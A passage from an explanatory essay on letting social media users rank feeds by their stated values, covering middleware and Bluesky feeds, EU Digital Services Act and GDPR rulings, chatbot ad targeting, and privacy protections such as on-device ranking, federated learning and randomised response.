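If platforms have little reason to offer better controls, others could supply them. Researchers call such software middleware because it sits between the platform and the user. Browser extensions are the simplest form, and most of the value-based feeds tested on X used one. They need no permission from the platform's engineers, but most can only reorder the posts the platform has already selected. Greenwood and Garg point out that this makes it harder to promote good posts than to push down bad ones. An extension can insert posts from elsewhere, as one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did with news, but then someone has to find and store them.

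Bluesky avoids this restriction with its open protocol, a public set of rules for exchanging posts that any developer can use. When someone opens an outside feed such as Paper Skygest, Bluesky sends their identifier to the feed's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for Bluesky to display. Bluesky doesn't limit which posts the list contains, so the developer controls both retrieval and ranking.

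Paper Skygest selects posts with simple rules. It receives all public posts and keeps those that link to a site for academic papers or contain at least three telltale keywords. For each user, it then picks the posts from accounts the user follows and prepares the list in advance so the feed opens quickly. A developer could replace the keywords with an LLM's ratings for Schwartz's values and sort by each user's weights. This would cost much more, because the LLM would have to read the many posts that a keyword search discards.

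People who can't program can build simpler feeds with tools such as Graze, which hosts thousands of feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Most of these feeds show everyone the same posts, since personalised feeds are harder to run. A shared feed can still reflect values if its maker designs it with them in mind, and users then only have to choose a maker they trust. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that people can drop a feed that shows too many advertisements without leaving the network, which gives its maker a reason to behave well.

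Choosing among feeds also takes effort. Cheng and colleagues warn that few people switch algorithms unless the benefit is clear, and that third-party algorithms might leak or misuse data. They suggest ready-made options and a side-by-side view of what each algorithm would show.

The main obstacle is that far more people use Meta's platforms than Bluesky. Bluesky had about 40 million accounts in October 2025, while Threads alone reached 500 million monthly users in June 2026, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026). An outside developer can't supply a feed for Facebook or Instagram the way anyone can for Bluesky.

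### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in plain language. If a platform offers several recommendation options, users must be able to choose one and change it easily. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

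In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how it had carried out this duty. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but people had trouble finding them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when users reopened them or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this interfered with users' freedom of choice. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a Dutch user had selected it, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the European Commission, not national courts, should decide such questions.

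A default can undermine a control, as this case shows. Users who have to choose the same feed every day will eventually forget, and the platform can then report that few people want it. Some options still take a fair amount of effort to use. For reels that aren't personalised, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* directs people to the search function in the Feeds tab, where the results depend on the term they enter. That suits someone looking for cake recipes, but it is a poor substitute for a feed, which people open because they don't have a search term in mind.

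A platform can also provide a feed without profiling by sorting posts by date, which ignores the user's values. A feed that ranked posts by Ines's slider settings would probably count as profiling, since it would use personal data to predict which posts she wanted. The Act therefore lets her refuse a feed based on her behaviour, but it doesn't require Facebook to offer her one based on her answers or to let an outside developer build one for her.

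## What does stating one's values reveal, and how can it be protected?

A feed can follow people's values only if some system records those values, and the record may contain things people tell few others. Written requests can be especially revealing. A woman who has had a miscarriage might ask a filter to hide posts about pregnancy, and anyone who read the request could guess why. Someone who asked for more posts by gay Catholics would reveal something about their religion and perhaps their sexuality. Until June 2026, people on Threads could make such requests only in public "Dear Algo" posts.

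### What the sliders give away

A slider setting is less direct than a sentence, but it can still hint at a user's political views. Kolluri and colleagues point out that values correlate with political views. Conservatives tend to put more weight on values such as tradition and security, and liberals on equality and the welfare of all.

A single value setting is weak evidence of a user's other traits. In the European survey that Borg and Bardi analysed, valuing tradition had a correlation of 0.27 with attending religious services. If both follow a bell curve, someone who values tradition more than most people has a 59 per cent chance of also attending services more than most people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, all pointing the same way, would raise the probability to 85 per cent. Real answers overlap, so five settings would raise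 it less. In VISTA's test on a survey that covered religion and politics, a person's other answers improved the predictions only slightly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people's slider settings for a feed only loosely match what they value in life, so an observer could easily misjudge someone's values from the settings. Wrong guesses can do harm too, for example if an employer acts on them.

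A user's exact settings can identify them. Each slider has nine positions, so someone who moves five of the 19 can produce any of about 381 million combinations. Many people would choose similar settings, but an unusual combination could still link one person's records across two databases that contain no names.

Companies already draw conclusions about people from how they use a service. According to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as account age, usage patterns and chat topics.

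### Where the data goes

A browser extension that filters or ranks a feed handles much more than its user's answers:

| Data | Who may receive it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, sliders and written requests | The tool's developer, and the model provider if the prompt includes them | Beliefs, health, fears |
| Posts from the user's feed | The developer and the model provider | The user's interests and contacts, and what other people wrote |
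| Record of hidden posts | The developer, and anyone who shares the computer | Subjects the user avoids |
| Corrections | The developer and often the model provider | The reasons behind a rule |

Corrections can reveal the most. Suppose a woman's filter for pregnancy posts also hides a photo of a friend's newborn. She writes that babies are fine but ultrasound scans aren't, which makes the reason for her request much clearer.

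Alexandria, the extension with 78 values, scrolls through the user's feed in the background and sends each post to the researchers' server, where GPT-4o-mini rates it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that this may worry users who haven't explicitly agreed to share their feeds or values with OpenAI. During the study, they also stored participants' value settings and feeds in a cloud database that only the research team could open.

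The extension hashed each participant's Twitter ID, replacing it with a scrambled code, before sending anything to the database. The researchers describe the stored data as de-identified. Hashing hides an ID from someone who glances at the database, but if the method uses no secret key, anyone with a list of Twitter IDs can hash them all and look for a match. The stored feed could also help identify a person, especially one who follows a small club and a local school.

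Which values a prompt lists affects what the model provider can learn about the user. Alexandria has GPT-4o-mini rate only the values that the user has turned up or down, so the provider can see from the prompts which values those are. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have GPT-4o rate all 19 values for everyone, so their prompts look the same whatever the user's settings. People set only about half of Alexandria's 78 values, so rating all of them for everyone would roughly double the number of ratings and cost more.

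Neither design protects the people who wrote the posts. Kolluri and colleagues note that most of the posts they process are already public. However, a user may follow private accounts, whose owners agreed to let that user read their posts but didn't agree to have an extension forward them to a company. The main text of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss privacy.

### What European law treats as sensitive

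The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some kinds of data extra protection. Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal, among other things, a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

A slider for tradition doesn't mention religion, so its legal status depends on whether Article 9 covers inferences. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in 2022 in case C-184/20 (available on BAILII). A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this information online, including their partners' names. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation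 from it.

The Court ruled that publishing data liable to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly falls under Article 9. The wording had left this unclear. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions or religion but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that inferences count only for the first group. The Court rejected this reading, partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal something about a person's health, and partly because excluding indirect disclosures would weaken the protection that the law was meant to give.

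A year later the Court applied Article 9 to social networks, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a network processes sensitive data when it collects data on a user's visits to certain websites and links it to the user's account, if this can reveal sensitive information. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives gay dating sites and political parties' websites as examples. The rule applies whether the information is about the user or somebody else, which matters for extensions that collect other people's posts.

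Article 9 has an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves, which the Court interpreted narrowly. Visiting a website doesn't count, and pressing a "Like" button there counts only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to let an unlimited number of people see it. A public "Dear Algo" post might meet that test, but a private slider setting wouldn't.

A written request that discloses an illness or a religion seems clearly to fall under Article 9. Sliders are harder to classify. A high setting for tradition makes religious belief only somewhat more likely, whereas a partner's name almost establishes sexual orientation, and the Lithuanian judgment sets no minimum strength for an inference. A cautious developer would ask for explicit consent for both kinds of input. A dominant network can obtain valid consent too, but the Court said that the network must prove users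 agreed freely and that its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they did.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Newman (2025), *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, a draft would have changed the treatment of sensitive data, but the Commission dropped that change from the final version. The proposal does include an exception for sensitive data incidentally included in the development or operation of AI systems, and *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports a call to clarify its scope. A broad exception could matter for tools that send whole feeds to an LLM.

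EU governments agreed on their own position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Such standards could settle whether a hashed ID is good enough. The governments still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the two rulings continue to apply.

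### Conversations that choose advertisements

A description of what someone wants to read also helps companies decide what to sell them. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements. Meta says, for example, that someone who chats about hiking may then see posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

Meta promises not to use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people advertisements. This list closely resembles the one in Article 9. In the announcement, Meta makes no such promise about posts and reels, so a chat about a miscarriage could still affect what appears in a user's feed, where someone looking over their shoulder might notice it.

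The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* reports that people can't opt out of this targeting, although the policy doesn't apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's privacy policy also allows it to record what other people tell the AI about a user. So a person who never uses Meta's AI might still appear in its records because a friend asked it for advice about them. Naidu's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025) describes a similar change on Instagram.

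A year later the exclusions were still in place, and users elsewhere still had no switch. Meanwhile other companies had started to put advertisements in their chatbots. In December 2026 Zoltan compared their rules:

| Chatbot | What can influence the advertisements | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | The current chat, rough location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats and saved memories | Turn personalisation off, though the current chat still counts |
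| Microsoft Copilot | The current chat; with personalisation on, also past chats, memories and other Microsoft data | Turn personalisation off |
| Meta AI | Chats, except on the topics Meta lists as sensitive | Keep WhatsApp separate from other Meta accounts |
| Gemini app | No advertisements yet, and Google doesn't use the chats for them by default | Avoid connecting the chats to Google's AI Mode |

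OpenAI says that advertisers don't receive people's chats and that it shows no advertisements near conversations about health or politics. Zoltan observes that nobody outside the company can verify how the system works. The personalised version isn't available in the EU, where ChatGPT chooses advertisements using only the current chat, location and language.

These rules cover conversations with the chatbots themselves. If Ines asks ChatGPT to help her describe her ideal feed, the description becomes part of the chat. Developers who pay to use a company's model in a filtering tool normally have a separate contract, so people who use the tool need to check its own policy.

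### Storing less

The simplest protection is to delete whatever the feed no longer needs. After a 57-item questionnaire, an app can keep the 19 resulting weights and discard the answers. It can also keep a rule such as "hide ultrasound scans" and delete the conversation that led to it. In the Lithuanian case, the Court similarly thought that a declaration could refer to a "spouse, cohabitee or partner" and their interests without publishing a name.

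Rounding the weights makes them less distinctive. If every slider had only the positions −1, 0 and 1, someone who moved five of them would have one of about 372,000 combinations, down from 381 million. But rounding also makes the feed less accurate. With w at 0.1, rounding Ines's 0.5 for achievement up to 1 would raise the climbing record's total from 0.60 to 0.90. The record would then rank above the repair day, at 0.75, although caring matters more to her than achievement.

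Deleting old data also makes mistakes harder to repair. Without the original answers, the app can't recalculate the weights when researchers improve the method. Without old corrections, it can't explain why it hides a post or test a new rule against earlier mistakes, as Promptimizer does. An app could keep this data for a short period by default and let users change the length.

### Keeping the profile on the device

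An app that ranks posts on the user's own device doesn't have to send the profile anywhere. Kolluri and colleagues suggest running an LLM locally, which would also keep the posts away from a model provider. The user would need a device with enough memory and might have to accept a slower or less accurate model. Running the model on a phone would also use more battery. The main social media apps don't generally let outsiders change their feeds on phones.

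If the list of values is fixed, the device doesn't need an LLM. A server can rate each public post once for all 19 values and send the ratings along with the post. The device then multiplies them by the user's weights, which the server never receives. Nineteen ratings from 0 to 6 fit into eight bytes, so the ratings for 270 posts take up about two kilobytes. This wouldn't work for Ines's request for jokes that are "funny but not mean", because no server has rated posts for it in advance.

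A written request can stay on the device if the server sends item embeddings instead. The device turns the request into a list of numbers and multiplies it by each item's list, using models trained in advance as in CTRL-Rec. If each list has 256 numbers and each number takes one byte, the download sizes are:

| Items | Download |
|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates for one feed | 0.26 megabytes |
| 87,000 films | 22 megabytes |
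| 10 million videos | 2.6 gigabytes |

Downloading lists for all the films is practical, but with ten million videos, most people would have to use a shortlist, which might contain no history documentaries. The device could ask the server for a broader selection, such as a thousand history programmes, but the server would then learn the topic. Companies may also be reluctant to share embeddings that competitors could copy.

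Keeping a request perfectly private protects what people say they want, but their behaviour can still reveal some of it. If the woman's phone removes every post about pregnancy, the platform may detect that she never stops to look at one. If Ines's phone picks a documentary, the service still records that she played it.

### Learning from many people's corrections

Developers also want to use users' corrections to improve the shared model. Federated learning lets them do this without collecting the corrections. The server sends each phone a copy of the model. The phone trains its copy on the corrections stored there and returns only the changes to the model's parameters, and the server averages the changes from many phones.

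Suppose the shared model rates sarcastic posts too highly for caring. Three users correct it, and their phones change one of its numbers by +0.06, −0.02 and +0.08. The server adds the average, +0.04, to that number in the shared model and sends out the new version.

A change can still reveal something about the corrections behind it. If one phone mostly alters the numbers that respond to words about pregnancy, whoever runs the server can guess what its owner has been correcting. To prevent this, the phones can disguise their changes with random numbers that cancel out when the changes are added together. For example, if one phone adds 5 to its change and another subtracts 5, the server gets the right total without receiving either phone's real change.

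This makes more work for phones and engineers. Phones may go offline halfway through, and engineers can't look at the original posts to find out why the model fails. Someone could also send false changes on purpose, which the disguise makes harder to detect. Federated learning keeps only the training data on people's phones. If the app then sends Ines's slider settings to a server to rank her feed, those settings are as exposed as before.

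### Adding noise to the answers

The average of many phones' changes, or any other published statistic, can also reveal something about one person. Differential privacy limits this by adding randomness. A method M satisfies it if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Changing one person's data can't make any result much more or less likely. The number ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

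Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, is a simple example of how this works. Suppose a platform wants to know how many users would like less religious content. Each person tosses two coins in private. If both land on heads, they give the opposite of their true answer. Otherwise, which happens with probability 3/4, they tell the truth.

If a share p of people would truly say yes, the share who do say yes is

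3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

When 40 per cent say yes, the true share, p, is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. Out of 1,000 people, 300 want less religious content, and 225 of them say so. Another 175 don't want less but say yes because of the coins. They make up nearly half of the 400 people who say yes, so nobody can learn much from one person's answer. Someone who wants less religious content is three times as likely to say yes as someone who doesn't, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

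With 1,000 people, the estimate would typically be off by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone answered honestly. To match the precision of honest answers, the platform would need about 4.6 times as many people, which large platforms can easily manage.

A personal filter relies on one person's answers, so adding more users wouldn't average out the errors. If Ines answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 19 values this way, about five of her answers would be wrong, and the chance of getting all 19 right would be 0.4 per cent. Her feed might wrongly promote power and hide caring.

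Nineteen noisy answers also protect her much less than one does. Each can triple the odds in favour of one profile over its exact opposite, so together they can multiply the odds by more than a billion. To keep ε at 1.1 for the whole set, she would have to answer each question truthfully only about 51 per cent of the time, and about nine of the 19 answers would be wrong. Repeating a question causes a similar problem, because averaging many noisy answers gradually reveals the true one. To prevent this, her phone would have to store its first noisy answer and give the same one each time.

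The method is more useful for learning what people in general want, for example to choose starting settings for newcomers. Ines's phone could rank her feed with her exact settings and send only noisy answers to the platform. In federated learning, phones or the server can also add noise to the model updates, though this makes the shared model somewhat less accurate.

### A statement or a history?

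Asking people for their values may also protect their privacy, if the alternative is to watch everything they do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that settings users can revisit don't require continuous monitoring or inference. All 19 sliders hold about 60 bits of information, less than eight typed letters. A platform's record of years of clicks holds far more, including things the user has forgotten. People can also check and correct a short statement of their values, whereas the woman who tried DiscomfortFilter hadn't known how Zhihu seemed to have profiled her.

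Length is a poor guide to sensitivity, however, since one sentence about a miscarriage can expose more than a thousand clicks on recipes. A platform can only guess why someone scrolls past pregnancy posts, which she may just find dull, but it doesn't have to guess if she explains why she wants them hidden. A statement is safest when it describes the content a person wants or doesn't want and leaves out the reason.

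Most of these systems collect the user's statement in addition to their history, whereas the argument also assumes that the statement replaces it. Carroll and colleagues add the request to an engagement score, so the platform keeps recording behaviour and also learns the request. An extension on X leaves X's own records unchanged and may send the feed to two more organisations. In these cases, stating one's values lets others find out more about the user.

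A platform could make the trade real by letting Ines's phone rank her feed. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. They could send those posts in date order, with shared ratings for each value, and her phone could put them in the order she wants. She would lose the jazz posts unless she asked for them, because her clicks reveal that interest and her sliders don't. The platform wouldn't need her settings or her history to produce the feed, but it would also have to stop using what she opens to build an advertising profile.
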